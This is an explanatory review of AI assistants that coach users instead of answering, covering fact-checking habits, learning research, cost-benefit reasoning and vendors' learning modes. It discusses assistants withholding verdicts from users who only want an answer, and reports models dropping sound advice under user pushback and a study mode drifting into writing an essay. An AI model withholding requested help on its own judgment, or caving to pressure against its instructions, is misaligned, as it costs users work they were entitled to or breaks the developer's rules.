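# AI assistants that coach users instead of answering: effects on skill, time and user acceptance

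## What it means for an assistant to coach instead of answer

A coaching assistant is a conversational AI that holds back the answer and guides the user towards finding it, or towards judging a claim the user has already met, in the hope that the user can later do the same alone. Developers have built such assistants for mathematics lessons, programming courses and checking claims found online. The usual contrast is with an answer engine, which users expect to return a finished answer at once. Expectation matters in that definition because the same underlying model can coach or answer depending on its instructions, and the user may not know which to expect.

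In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked participants in an experiment, "Does traction help low back pain?" Traction means pulling on the spine, by hand or with a machine. The two replies to this question below are invented for illustration.

An answer engine gives the user an answer within seconds, that traction does little for most people with low back pain, and the user reads it and closes the tab.

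A coaching assistant replies by asking where the user read about traction and who publishes that page. The publisher turns out to be a clinic that sells traction sessions, so the assistant suggests opening a second tab to see what people with no financial interest in traction have written. Then it asks what kind of study would show whether traction works. If the user doesn't know, it explains that a fair test would randomly assign similar patients to traction or no traction, and that several such tests together give stronger evidence than one. Some minutes later, the user is looking at a review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, and reaches their own conclusion.

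The evidence is less clear than the quick "no" suggests. The Cochrane reviewers drew on 32 studies, rated the evidence from very low to moderate in quality, and found few good studies that separated patients with sciatica (nerve pain running down the leg) from patients without it. Bink and colleagues, relying on Cochrane, counted "unhelpful" as the correct answer. But a 2025 trial, *Lumbar Tractions in Radicular Pain Caused by Herniated Disc*, enrolled 424 people with nerve pain from a damaged disc and found that traction plus medical treatment worked better than medical treatment alone. After one month, 62% of the traction group had improved by at least a quarter. So the answer depends on the patient. A good answer engine could explain all of this too, but with the coaching assistant, the user does more of the work of reaching that conclusion.

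### Degrees of withholding

"Holding back the answer" covers several quite different designs:

- The assistant never gives the answer. The digital literacy copilot of Bink and colleagues follows this rule, and offers only ways of checking.
- The assistant gives hints first. For traction it might suggest looking for a review that pools many trials, then name Cochrane, then point to the relevant passage, and only then state the conclusion. Designers often write such a sequence down as a help ladder, a ranked list of kinds of help from encouragement up to the full solution.
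- The assistant answers only after an attempt. The user has to commit to something ("probably not, because the only page in favour is selling it") before seeing the verdict.
- The assistant shows evidence without a verdict. It does the searching, and the user does the judging.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system of the same name that has a mode of the last kind. The user chooses among four buttons, which fetch background on the source, earlier professional fact-checks, the strongest arguments on both sides, or evidence on smaller sub-questions. After each batch of evidence, the system invites the user to make a provisional judgment before it offers more. Because professional fact-checks usually include a verdict, the system can pass on someone else's conclusion even while withholding its own.

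Because of these differences, a result about an assistant that gives the answer after one lazy guess may not apply to one that never gives it.

Coaching has a different purpose from refusing a harmful request, although the two can look alike to a frustrated user. When an assistant declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, its developers don't want the user to get that information from any source. The developers of a coaching assistant want the user to have the answer, but to work it out themselves. A failed refusal may therefore get someone hurt, whereas a coaching assistant that gives away the answer, which researchers call answer leakage, deprives the user of some practice.

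### The checking habits that these assistants teach

An assistant that withholds an answer needs to offer something else. For claims found online, it normally offers an evaluation strategy, which is a repeatable procedure for judging whether a claim or source should be believed.

The best known is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to read about it elsewhere. The name comes from the browser tabs that readers open side by side. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared an article on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The College split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and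 has an estimated 200 to 500 members. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while five of the historians hedged and 60% of the students chose the College.

The fact-checkers did better by reading less. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page, typed the organisation's name into Google and learned from Wikipedia what sort of body it was. He went back to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, and now recognised a bland phrase about not singling out any group as a comment on gay pupils. As a procedure, that comes to:

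1. Leave the page early, before reading it closely.
2. Search for the name of the person or organisation behind it.
3. See what others say about them.
4. Go back and read the page with that in mind, if it still seems worth reading.

Most of the historians read vertically, which means they stayed on the site and examined it from top to bottom. Seven of the ten remarked on the article's list of references and took it as a good sign. References are weaker evidence of quality on a web page than in an archive, because anyone can add them to a page.

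A second task concerned minimumwage.com, a site run by a self-described research institute. A public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries had created the institute. Fact-checkers took 51 seconds on average to find the institute, compared with 3 minutes 40 seconds for historians and 5 minutes 18 seconds for students. All ten fact-checkers went on to find the firm, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

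One historian opened a new tab, but she typed the site's name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading vertically, within the site itself. Lateral reading therefore depends on ordinary search skill, and an assistant that only tells people to "check other sources" may leave them stuck at the same point.

Wineburg and McGrew studied only ten fact-checkers, who differ from undergraduates in many ways besides their use of lateral reading. Their study describes what skilled people do, but it doesn't show that novices gain as much from copying them. Churina and colleagues conclude from earlier teaching studies that instruction in lateral reading improved both use of the strategy and accuracy, although learners continued to trust weak cues.

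SIFT packages similar advice as four moves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy educator, had been teaching the moves since 2017 and gave them their acronym in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* (2019), where he describes lateral reading as a principle beneath at least two of them. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, explains each one. Here they are, applied to an imaginary clinic page that recommends traction and cites a trial:

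1. Stop. Before reading or sharing, the user asks whether they know this clinic and its reputation. The move has a second use later on, when the checking has wandered off on a tangent and the user needs to remember what they wanted to know. Somebody deciding whether to share a link can stop much sooner than somebody deciding on treatment.
2. Investigate the source. About a minute is enough to learn that the clinic sells traction. This doesn't make the claim false, but it changes how to read the page.
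3. Find better coverage. Often the user cares about the claim and has no interest in the page that happened to carry it. They can then drop the clinic altogether and look for the best source on traction, or scan several to see where expert opinion lies. This is the move that leads to Cochrane.
4. Trace the claim to its original context. The user opens the cited trial and checks what it was about. If it enrolled only people with nerve pain from a herniated disc, the clinic has stretched it by promising relief for back pain in general.

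Caulfield argues that the web strips away context and that the moves usually restore it. They don't have to produce a verdict of true or false. In the traction case, the fourth move shows that a discouraging review and a positive trial only seem to contradict each other, because their findings are about different groups of patients.

The Digital Inquiry Group's *Teaching Click Restraint*, a set of classroom lessons, defines click restraint as resisting the urge to click the first search result and scanning the results page instead. The user checks who publishes each result and reads the short extracts before picking one. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, a fact-checker passed over the first four results on the minimum-wage institute and chose one that identified the institute as a front group. Click restraint is also useful in a search for traction, which could easily put clinics and equipment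 makers at the top.

### Boosts and nudges

Assistants that coach attempt what behavioural scientists call a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define a boost as an intervention that targets a person's competence, and contrast it with a nudge, which steers behaviour by changing the setting in which people choose while leaving every option open. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is a nudge, because it works through inertia and doesn't require them to learn anything about pensions. For online claims, a search engine that ranked reliable pages higher would be nudging its users, while *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) lists training in lateral reading as a boost.

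Some boosts are short-term, and an example from Herzog and Hertwig makes the distinction clear. In a clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis. A particular set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. Most people find it hard to work out how likely sepsis is, given the symptoms, until they picture 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those show the symptoms. Of the 90 without sepsis, nine also show them. The probability is therefore 8/(8 + 9), or about 47%.

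When a health authority presents figures as counts of patients instead of percentages, readers get a short-term boost: they reason better about that one problem. Readers who are taught to turn percentages into counts themselves can also handle later problems that nobody has converted for them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a computer tutorial that taught this skill, and learners' performance had not dropped 15 weeks later.

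They also propose a test for telling the two kinds of intervention apart, which is to remove one that works and see whether the change in behaviour lasts. If behaviour goes back to where it was, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the change persists, it was more likely a boost, because a competence belongs to the person and should remain when the tool is gone. They allow that a nudge repeated for long enough can also leave a habit behind. A lasting competence is useful in practice because people meet dubious claims in group chats and waiting rooms, where no designer has set things up to help them.

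By this standard, calling a coaching assistant a boost describes its goal. If users check claims well while using the assistant but return to their old habits once they stop, it hasn't given them a long-term boost, however educational the conversation felt.

Boosts also need the user's cooperation. Herzog and Hertwig warn that boosts are unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to develop the competence, and they stress that people must be free to decline. An assistant that never gives the answer doesn't fit this last condition well, because users can decline the lesson only by leaving.

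### What a study can measure

Evaluations of coaching assistants report four kinds of outcome, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

Assisted performance is how well a person does while the assistant is available. It is a poor measure of learning, because people who have learned nothing will still do very well if the assistant usually gives them the right answer.

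Unassisted performance is how well the same person does once the assistant is gone. The choice of test question matters a great deal, because a user who answers the traction question correctly again ten days later may just remember the answer. Asking about something the assistant never discussed, such as melatonin for jet lag, tests for transfer, which means better unassisted performance on new cases. Churina and colleagues therefore used both repeated and new claims in their follow-up. They were also cautious about repeated claims because seeing a claim again tends to make it seem truer, whether or not it is true.

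Measures of time and engagement cover minutes spent, messages sent, searches run and pages opened. A higher number can be a drawback as much as a benefit. A long conversation may mean that the user was thinking hard or that they kept asking for the answer, and it also takes time they could have spent reading sources.

Satisfaction is what users report about the experience. People can enjoy a session that teaches them nothing, and they can resent one that works.

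The trade-off behind all this is that the user pays in time and effort now for a skill that may or may not come. Some invented numbers make the terms clearer. Suppose coaching costs *c* extra minutes today, the skill takes hold with probability *p*, and the user later meets *n* claims on which the skill is worth *b* minutes each, counting avoided mistakes as time saved. Coaching then pays off when

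*p* × *n* × *b* > *c*.

With five extra minutes today and 20 later claims worth two minutes each, *p* has to exceed one in eight, which seems a low threshold. The threshold is higher for someone who always has a reliable answer engine, because they gain less from the skill and *b* is smaller. The skill is more useful to someone whose answer engine is sometimes confidently wrong. The calculation also treats coaching as all or nothing, but a designer can choose how much help to give and when. Education researchers call this problem the assistance dilemma.

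## When learning theory says that holding back an answer helps

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007, in a review of experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that set school problems and offer hints on each step. The dilemma is how much a tutor should help, since too much help does the learner's thinking for them and too little leaves them stuck. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a wiki entry from a learning-science research centre, calls this question central to the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. It predicts that neither side will prove entirely right, because the best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and what the student already knows.

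*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies the dilemma to current AI assistants and finds that they tend to help too much. Language models played both the students and the teachers, so the paper is better evidence about how assistants behave than about how people learn.

### The case for withholding

People tend to remember information better if they produced it themselves, a tendency psychologists call the generation effect. In a 1978 study by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf, some participants read word pairs such as "rapid, fast", while others saw "rapid, f" and had to supply the second word. Those who supplied it remembered more of the words later. The task was easy, so the benefit didn't depend on a long struggle.

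UCLA psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or less accurate but improve what people retain. Testing oneself is one of them. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who read a passage twice recalled 81% of it five minutes later, compared with 75% for students who read it once and then tried to write it down from memory. After a week, the rereaders recalled 42%, compared with 56% for those who had written it down from memory.

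Learners can also misjudge their own learning. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) warns that having an AI do the hard part "feels like learning while it happens". It also cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which an unrestricted AI harmed students' learning, and giving hints instead of answers essentially erased that harm.

According to Bjork, a difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. A user who half remembers what a randomised trial is may gain from trying to recall it before the assistant explains, but for someone who has never heard of one, holding back only delays the explanation.

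Productive failure goes further by having people attempt problems they will probably get wrong. Manu Kapur, the learning scientist who developed the method, has students work on a problem before they learn the concept behind it. They might try to invent a measure of how consistent a footballer's scoring is, and then learn about standard deviation. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for problem solving first over instruction first.

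According to Tech & Learning's *Study*, an article about the same research, second and fifth graders did not benefit from attempting problems before instruction as older students did, and for procedural skills both orders worked equally well. Sinha's example is that students can learn to compute a standard deviation in either order, but attempting a problem first appears to work much better if they need to understand why the steps work or apply the idea somewhere new.

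Students in both orders get the full explanation, and only its timing differs, so these results don't support an assistant that never gives the answer. Kapur told Terada, in an interview for the education site Edutopia, that failure by itself can't get students to assemble knowledge, and that a teacher or expert has to explain the problem and its solution. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) makes the same point about AI tutors: an early attempt helps only if somebody pulls the attempts together in a consolidation phase afterward. Unresolved confusion tends to lead to frustration and then giving up. For the traction question, an assistant that applied productive failure faithfully would let the user commit to a verdict, then show them a complete check and point out where theirs differed.

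### The case for showing how it's done

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argue that most novices learn badly when teachers leave them to find things out for themselves. Their argument starts from working memory, the part of the mind that handles what a person is currently thinking about. It loses almost all new information within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it. It holds about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and may be able to process just two or three at once. These limits largely disappear for material a person already knows well, because long-term memory supplies it in organised chunks.

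A novice searching for a solution has to keep the goal, the current position and the possible next moves in mind at once. That can use up all of working memory and leave none for noticing the general pattern. So a person may solve a problem, even after a long effort, and learn almost nothing from it.

A worked example, a problem shown with its full solution, removes the need to search for a solution. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving equivalent problems, and other researchers have since replicated this with many kinds of learners and material. Kirschner and colleagues also cite Clark's review of about 70 studies. In several of those studies, weaker students scored lower on tests after loosely guided lessons than before them.

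Problem-based learning in medical schools is a close parallel to a coaching assistant. Groups of students diagnose a patient's symptoms, and a supervisor suggests alternatives and sources but is told not to solve the problem for them. One large review found that these students scored lower in basic science and studied more hours a day than conventionally taught students. They got better marks for clinical performance but also ordered more unnecessary tests. A second review found no clinical advantage.

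Kirschner and colleagues blame part of this on a confusion between practising a discipline and learning it. Their warning applies to lateral reading, or leaving a page early to check its claims elsewhere, which Wineburg and McGrew identified by watching professional fact-checkers. Even if this is the best way to check a claim, novices shouldn't necessarily learn it by simply doing it. A novice might learn more from watching a complete check of another claim, such as whether copper bracelets relieve arthritis, before trying the traction page.

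How much of this critique applies to coaching assistants depends on what they offer in place of the answer. Kirschner and colleagues approve of process worksheets, which describe the phases of a task and give rules of thumb for each, and report that law students who had them built better cases. An assistant that walks users through Caulfield's four moves is close to a process worksheet, while one that replies to every question with another question is much closer to what they criticize. Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) restated the case and opposed the view that everyone, including novices, learns best from lessons with unguided or even partly guided segments. By that stricter standard, many help ladders start with too little help for a beginner.

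*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that students learn from full solutions only when they explain the reason for each step to themselves. An answer engine that says only that traction does little for most back pain shows no steps, so the worked-example effect doesn't support this kind of reply. A reply that sets out every step of the check is closer to a worked example, if the user reads it with some care.

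### Novices and experts

Guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know more. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) collects experiments that show this. In one, on coordinate geometry, 21 less knowledgeable high-school students did 1.20 standard deviations better with worked examples than with problem solving, a very large effect. The 21 more knowledgeable students did 0.36 standard deviations better with problem solving. Another experiment followed the same trainees as they learned to write equations for relay circuits. Worked examples beat exploration by 0.69 standard deviations at the start, but after several training sessions exploration was ahead by 0.33.

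Kalyuga attributes the reversal to redundancy. Experienced learners already have a procedure in memory, and reconciling it with a written explanation takes effort they could have spent on the problem. The experiments were small and used narrow tasks with definite right answers. The pattern also doesn't always appear. In *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014) compared four kinds of material. They found worked examples the most efficient in time and mental effort, but were surprised that no kind suited students with high or low prior knowledge better than the others.

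The theories mostly agree that an expert, such as someone who checks claims for a living, should get the question and work on it without help, although experts have little to learn from doing so. They also agree that a complete beginner who can't make a sensible attempt needs to see a demonstration.

Researchers disagree about how to teach the large group between novices and experts, people who know a little. Cognitive load theory, the basis of Kirschner and colleagues' argument, implies that these people should see a solution first. Kapur's results favour letting them try first, at least when the aim is to understand a concept. Checking a claim involves learning both procedures and concepts. Searching for the publisher's name in a second tab is a procedure, so a demonstration should teach it as well as anything. Why a review of many trials usually outweighs one trial is a concept, so trying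 to work it out before seeing the explanation may be worth the effort. The same user can also be an expert at one step and a novice at the next, so an assistant that sets one level of help for the whole conversation will probably give too much or too little at some steps.

Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, propose an equation for finding the best level of help:

*L* = [*P* × *S*<sub>b</sub> + (1 − *P*) × *F*<sub>b</sub>] / [*P* × *S*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *P*) × *F*<sub>c</sub>]

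Here *L* is learning per unit of cost, and *P* is the chance that the learner succeeds at the practice task. *S*<sub>b</sub> and *F*<sub>b</sub> are the benefits of succeeding and failing, and *S*<sub>c</sub> and *F*<sub>c</sub> are the costs. More help raises *P* but lowers *S*<sub>b</sub>, because people learn less from a success that is mostly someone else's work. As help increases, learning therefore follows an inverted U, rising up to a point and then falling.

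The figures below are invented to show how this works. Costs are in minutes, and a failure always teaches one unit.

| Help given | Units learned from a success | Minutes if success / failure | Novice's chance of success | Novice's units per minute | Experienced user's chance | Experienced user's units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 1 / none fail | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
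| Hint | 4 | 2 / 4 | 80% | 1.4 | 100% | 2.0 |
| No help | 8 | 3 / 6 | 10% | 0.3 | 90% | 2.2 |

The novice does best with a hint, and the experienced user does slightly better with no help. Productive failure is a claim about *F*<sub>b</sub>, the value of a failure. If a good explanation afterwards raised that value from one unit to eight, the novice's figure for "no help" would rise from 0.3 to 1.4, level with the hint, before counting the minutes the explanation takes. Pavlik and Koedinger reported a working model for the spacing of practice but were still developing one for the balance between examples and problems. The values for checking claims online are guesswork.

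### An early test with an AI's explanations

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested what happens when an AI gives its reasons but not its conclusion. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre). Each person answered 24 questions, three on each of eight nutrition facts (for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat). The first question on a fact measured what the person already knew, the second came with one of the designs being tested, and the third, on different meals, measured what they had learned. Questions on different facts were mixed together in random order. A typical participant finished in six minutes.

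The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant". Participants heard that it was right most of the time, and in fact it was always right. Gajos and Mamykina tried three designs, each in its own experiment:

- Participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing.
- Participants chose, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer.
- Participants saw only the explanation, and had to work out which meal it favoured.

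Every experiment also had two comparison conditions without AI advice. In one, participants learned only whether their answer was correct. In the other, they also got the explanation after answering.

The scores are normalised changes. For someone who improves, the normalised change is the share of the possible improvement they achieved, so a person who goes from half right to three-quarters right scores 0.5.

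| AI design (participants) | Gain while the AI helped | Learning with the AI design | Learning with correctness feedback only | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then both (268) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three designs improved the decisions people made with the AI's help, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than just being told whether their answers were correct. A replication reached the same conclusions, though the paper gives its size as both 270 and 300. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids, in which people found their way equally well with and without arrows on a map but learned more about the area without them.

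The second row suggests that attempting an answer isn't enough. Participants committed to an answer first, as the generation effect would recommend, but learned nothing measurable from the advice that followed. People in the last column also answered first, then got a verdict with an explanation, and learned about as much as the explanation-only group. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own answer more closely than optional advice from a machine. Another possible reason is that participants given advice simply accepted or rejected the recommended meal. Either way, the experiments don't show that an assistant has to withhold the verdict permanently, since people also learned when they got a clear verdict with reasons after an attempt.

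The explanation-only design also withheld very little. If only one of the meals contains avocado, a user who reads "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is one short step from the answer, while a user checking a medical claim has many more steps to take. The test came minutes later and covered the same facts, so the study shows that people could apply a fact to a new meal, but not whether they had become better judges of meals in general. No single experiment compared all three AI designs, and the screen drew attention to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the others. The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, so these results don't show whether participants would have caught one.

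The benefit was also uneven across participants. With explanations alone, people who said they enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.388 for learning, compared with 0.255 for those who enjoy it less. The two groups did not differ significantly in either comparison condition.

### When coaching pays for itself

Even a method that works may not be worth the user's time. The calculation for a single coached claim extends easily to a series. With *c* and *p* as before, *k* coached tasks instead of one, and *s* minutes saved on each of the *n* later tasks that the user does alone, coaching pays in time when

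*p* × *n* × *s* > *k* × *c*.

In an example with invented numbers, coaching adds three minutes to each of ten tasks, or 30 minutes in total. If the skill has an even chance of transferring and saves two minutes per task when it does, the average saving is one minute per later task, so *n* must exceed 30. Reaching that number takes about seven months for a person who checks one claim a week, and two and a half years for a person who checks one a month and may well have forgotten the skill by then.

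The result depends heavily on *p*. If the chance of transfer is 0.1, *n* must exceed 150. Because people also learn from good explanations, *p* should count only what coaching adds. If the chance of picking up the skill is 0.5 with coaching and 0.3 with well-explained answers, *p* is 0.2, and the threshold for *n* rises from 30 to 75.

The formula leaves out the harm from errors, which may matter more than the minutes it counts. Somebody who wrongly trusts a clinic's page can spend weeks on useless sessions. If the skill lowers the chance of a wrong conclusion by five percentage points, and a wrong conclusion wastes an hour on average, then a user who has the skill saves an average of three more minutes on each later task, and the threshold drops from 30 tasks to 12. But users can also go wrong during the coaching, on questions that an answer engine would have got right. If that happens on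 an extra 5% of coached tasks, the time lost to coaching doubles to 60 minutes and the threshold rises to 24 tasks.

The calculation also ignores that coaching more tasks should raise *p*, so *k* and *p* aren't independent. It leaves out that skills fade and that some users will quit halfway, after spending extra time for no benefit. The calculation can still be useful, but it can't give a precise break-even point.

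### If the assistant is always available

All of this assumes that the user will someday do the task alone. If the assistant is always on their phone, the number of times they do so (*n*) approaches zero, and then coaching can't save as much time as it takes, however well it teaches. The user may even save time by forgetting the skill, because asking the assistant takes seconds and lateral reading takes a minute or more.

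The best reply is that somebody has to check the assistant. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) found that much of the critical thinking they reported when using AI was checking its output. If a person asks 1,000 questions a year and 5% of the answers are both important and doubtful enough to check, *n* is 50 a year, which is above the threshold in the first illustration. This reply gets weaker as assistants become more accurate, and a second assistant can do some of the checking, although it may share the first one's mistakes. The skill of investigating a source also helps less with a chatbot's answer than with a web page, because the answer has no publisher with a reputation to look up. Finding better coverage and tracing a claim to its original context work as before.

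People also sometimes have to manage without the assistant, such as in an exam or in the middle of a conversation. This is a serious argument for coaching students, since an exam may decide their grade. For most adults such moments are rare, and few involve a claim that can't wait ten minutes. More often, the assistant is available but the user doesn't think to ask because the claim looked fine. Better answers won't help with that unless assistants start to flag dubious claims without being asked. But it is a reason to teach people when to doubt a claim, which is a much smaller skill than doing the whole check.

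Some skills matter mainly because other skills depend on them. A cognitive psychologist argues in AIhub's *How does AI affect how we learn* (2025) that handing work to a machine can be useful once people have the foundations, but that they can't form those foundations without doing the initial work themselves. The argument is persuasive for a pupil who will need algebra next year, but less so for an adult with a single question about back pain, unless that adult goes on to read a lot of medical research.

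Finally, people may want to judge claims for themselves even if it never saves them time. The formula can't include this, and doesn't need to, because valuing the skill for its own sake is reason enough to accept the coaching. Schools can reasonably go further, since teaching pupils to think for themselves is part of their job. But a patient who only wants to know about traction before tomorrow's appointment hasn't asked to be taught, and an assistant that coaches them anyway is using their time for a goal that isn't theirs.

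## How assistants are instructed, built and tested to hold back answers

A language model could either answer the patient who asks about traction or teach the patient how to work out the answer. The company that trained the model, the developer or school that built a product on it, and the patient all influence which it does.

### Who decides that the assistant should coach

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 revision, names five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating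 human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values can conflict for the patient, because a quick verdict on a claim is faithful to the request, but a lesson in checking claims might do more to help the patient understand the next claim.

OpenAI lets its model prompt reflection but not act on its own guess about where that reflection would lead, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully, and OpenAI accepts that a choice that "seems harder in the moment" may better serve a person's deeper commitments. But OpenAI says a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". On this reading, an assistant can offer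 to show the patient how to check the claim, but it shouldn't withhold the verdict if the patient declines.

OpenAI has written that its goal is to benefit humanity but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously, so a model shouldn't decide on its own to coach people for the good of society. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that consists of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. A school that builds a tutor on one of these models can therefore tell it to withhold answers, and a pupil's demand for an answer doesn't override that instruction. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.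 OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have clear-cut answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. In one example, a user might regret sending an angry email, and few people would resent a word of caution. A harder case is a student who said in September that they wanted to learn to program, but who demands finished code in December, an hour before a deadline. Both wishes are the student's own. The Spec seems to favour reminding the student of the earlier goal and then writing the code, unless a developer has ruled that out.

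Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, though some people do. It also matters whether Claude can reasonably infer that a form of dependence is against the person's long-term interest. This gives Claude somewhat more room to guess than OpenAI's wording does.

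Both companies appeal to what a user would think on reflection, which the assistant usually can't observe. It could ask ("Do you want the answer, or do you want to see how to check this?"), which would take the user a few seconds. Instead, the companies have mostly let users switch coaching on or off.

### Learning modes and their off switches

OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. Users select it from a menu, and at launch they could turn it on and off during a conversation. OpenAI built it from written instructions, which it developed with teachers and researchers, rather than training a separate model.

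Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and offered it to all Claude users that August as one of several conversation styles. Users can leave it by picking another style. The version for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes all but a few chosen pieces of a program and marks the gaps for the user to fill in.

Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini assistant in August 2025, also as an option that users select. In November 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google was bringing it to Search and to Google Classroom, which many schools use to set and collect work. The Classroom version is going to schools worldwide that have already enabled Gemini, and the Search version starts as a pilot in selected American schools, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026).

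Google plans to turn off Gemini and several related products by default for school-age accounts, leaving administrators to turn them on, and expects to make the change in early 2027. A district that blocks the AI tools will also lose Google's ordinary search engine on those accounts because, as Phillips told the New York Times, "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Administrators can use these controls to allow or block the products, but the controls don't by themselves keep pupils in the coaching mode. A pupil with a phone can also open a different chatbot.

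A patient with an appointment tomorrow should clearly be able to leave coaching mode easily. The case is less clear for a 14-year-old with algebra homework, who may leave just when attempting the problem would have taught them something. A teacher who wants the coaching to continue at that point needs an assistant that keeps withholding the answer when the student presses for it.

### Why a prompt alone gives way

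The easiest way to get an assistant to coach users is with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. Bink and colleagues gave their digital literacy copilot its rules this way. A system prompt takes an afternoon to write and often works when the user cooperates.

The instruction to hold back answers conflicts with the model's training. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and a finished answer tends to look more helpful than a question. Learning Commons' *Withholding Answers* (2026), the documentation for an automated test of feedback on pupils' writing, warns of "answer-giving drift", the tendency of models tuned for helpfulness to supply the evidence or write out the full revision.

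Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that a single prompt is expected to do too much. It has to make the tutor warm, keep it asking questions, stop it from revealing the solution and keep it factual, and these aims conflict under pressure. When a frustrated student says for the third time that they just need the line of code, being warm and withholding the answer call for different replies. Pisan calls the required behaviour "refusal-under-knowledge", because the tutor could produce the answer and the student knows it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not obviously prepare it to refuse this one.

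In one educator's trial, study mode gradually did most of the thinking for an essay, although the educator never tricked it or insisted on an answer. Each step looked like reasonable help. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), the educator asked for help with a college essay on whether social media is good or bad for society. Study mode replied that it would help but wouldn't write the paper, and it began well by encouraging the writer to pick a side. When the writer chose the negative side, it listed common harms to choose from without first asking for the writer's own ideas. It then offered a thesis sentence with three blanks. When the writer submitted an opening paragraph, it gave a fair critique and then a rewritten version as an "example", which a student could have pasted straight into the essay.

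This was one person's experience in February 2026, and OpenAI can revise the mode at any time. The same educator found the mode good at specific mathematics questions. It caught a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and led the user through correcting it.

Newer models also change their advice when users object. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with simulated users, including a client who objected to a recommendation about put options (contracts to sell shares at a fixed price) without offering new facts. On that question, 17 of the models' first answers matched the advice preferred in the experts' scoring guide, and the models withdrew 16 of them after the objection. Some of the replacement advice may have been defensible, and changing advice is different from revealing a secret. But a model that drops a sound recommendation because the client is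 unhappy seems unlikely to withhold a solution for long if its only instruction to do so is one paragraph in its prompt.

Learning Commons' test is one way to catch such slips. A language model reads a pupil's text and the feedback on it, then scores the feedback 1 if it guides the pupil with hints or questions, and 0 if it supplies the evidence, rewrites the response or otherwise comes close to a complete answer. Study mode's rewritten paragraph would presumably score 0, while the score for the fill-in-the-blank thesis is less certain. Because each piece of feedback is scored separately, five hints in a row could all pass even if together they amount to the answer.

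### A tutor with the limits outside the model

Pisan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington Bothell, designed a tutor that limits help using components separate from the model that talks to the student. These components set the limit and check each reply against it. The tutor serves two undergraduate courses in data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. It answers in the instructor's voice, which Pisan distilled from several hundred lecture transcripts.

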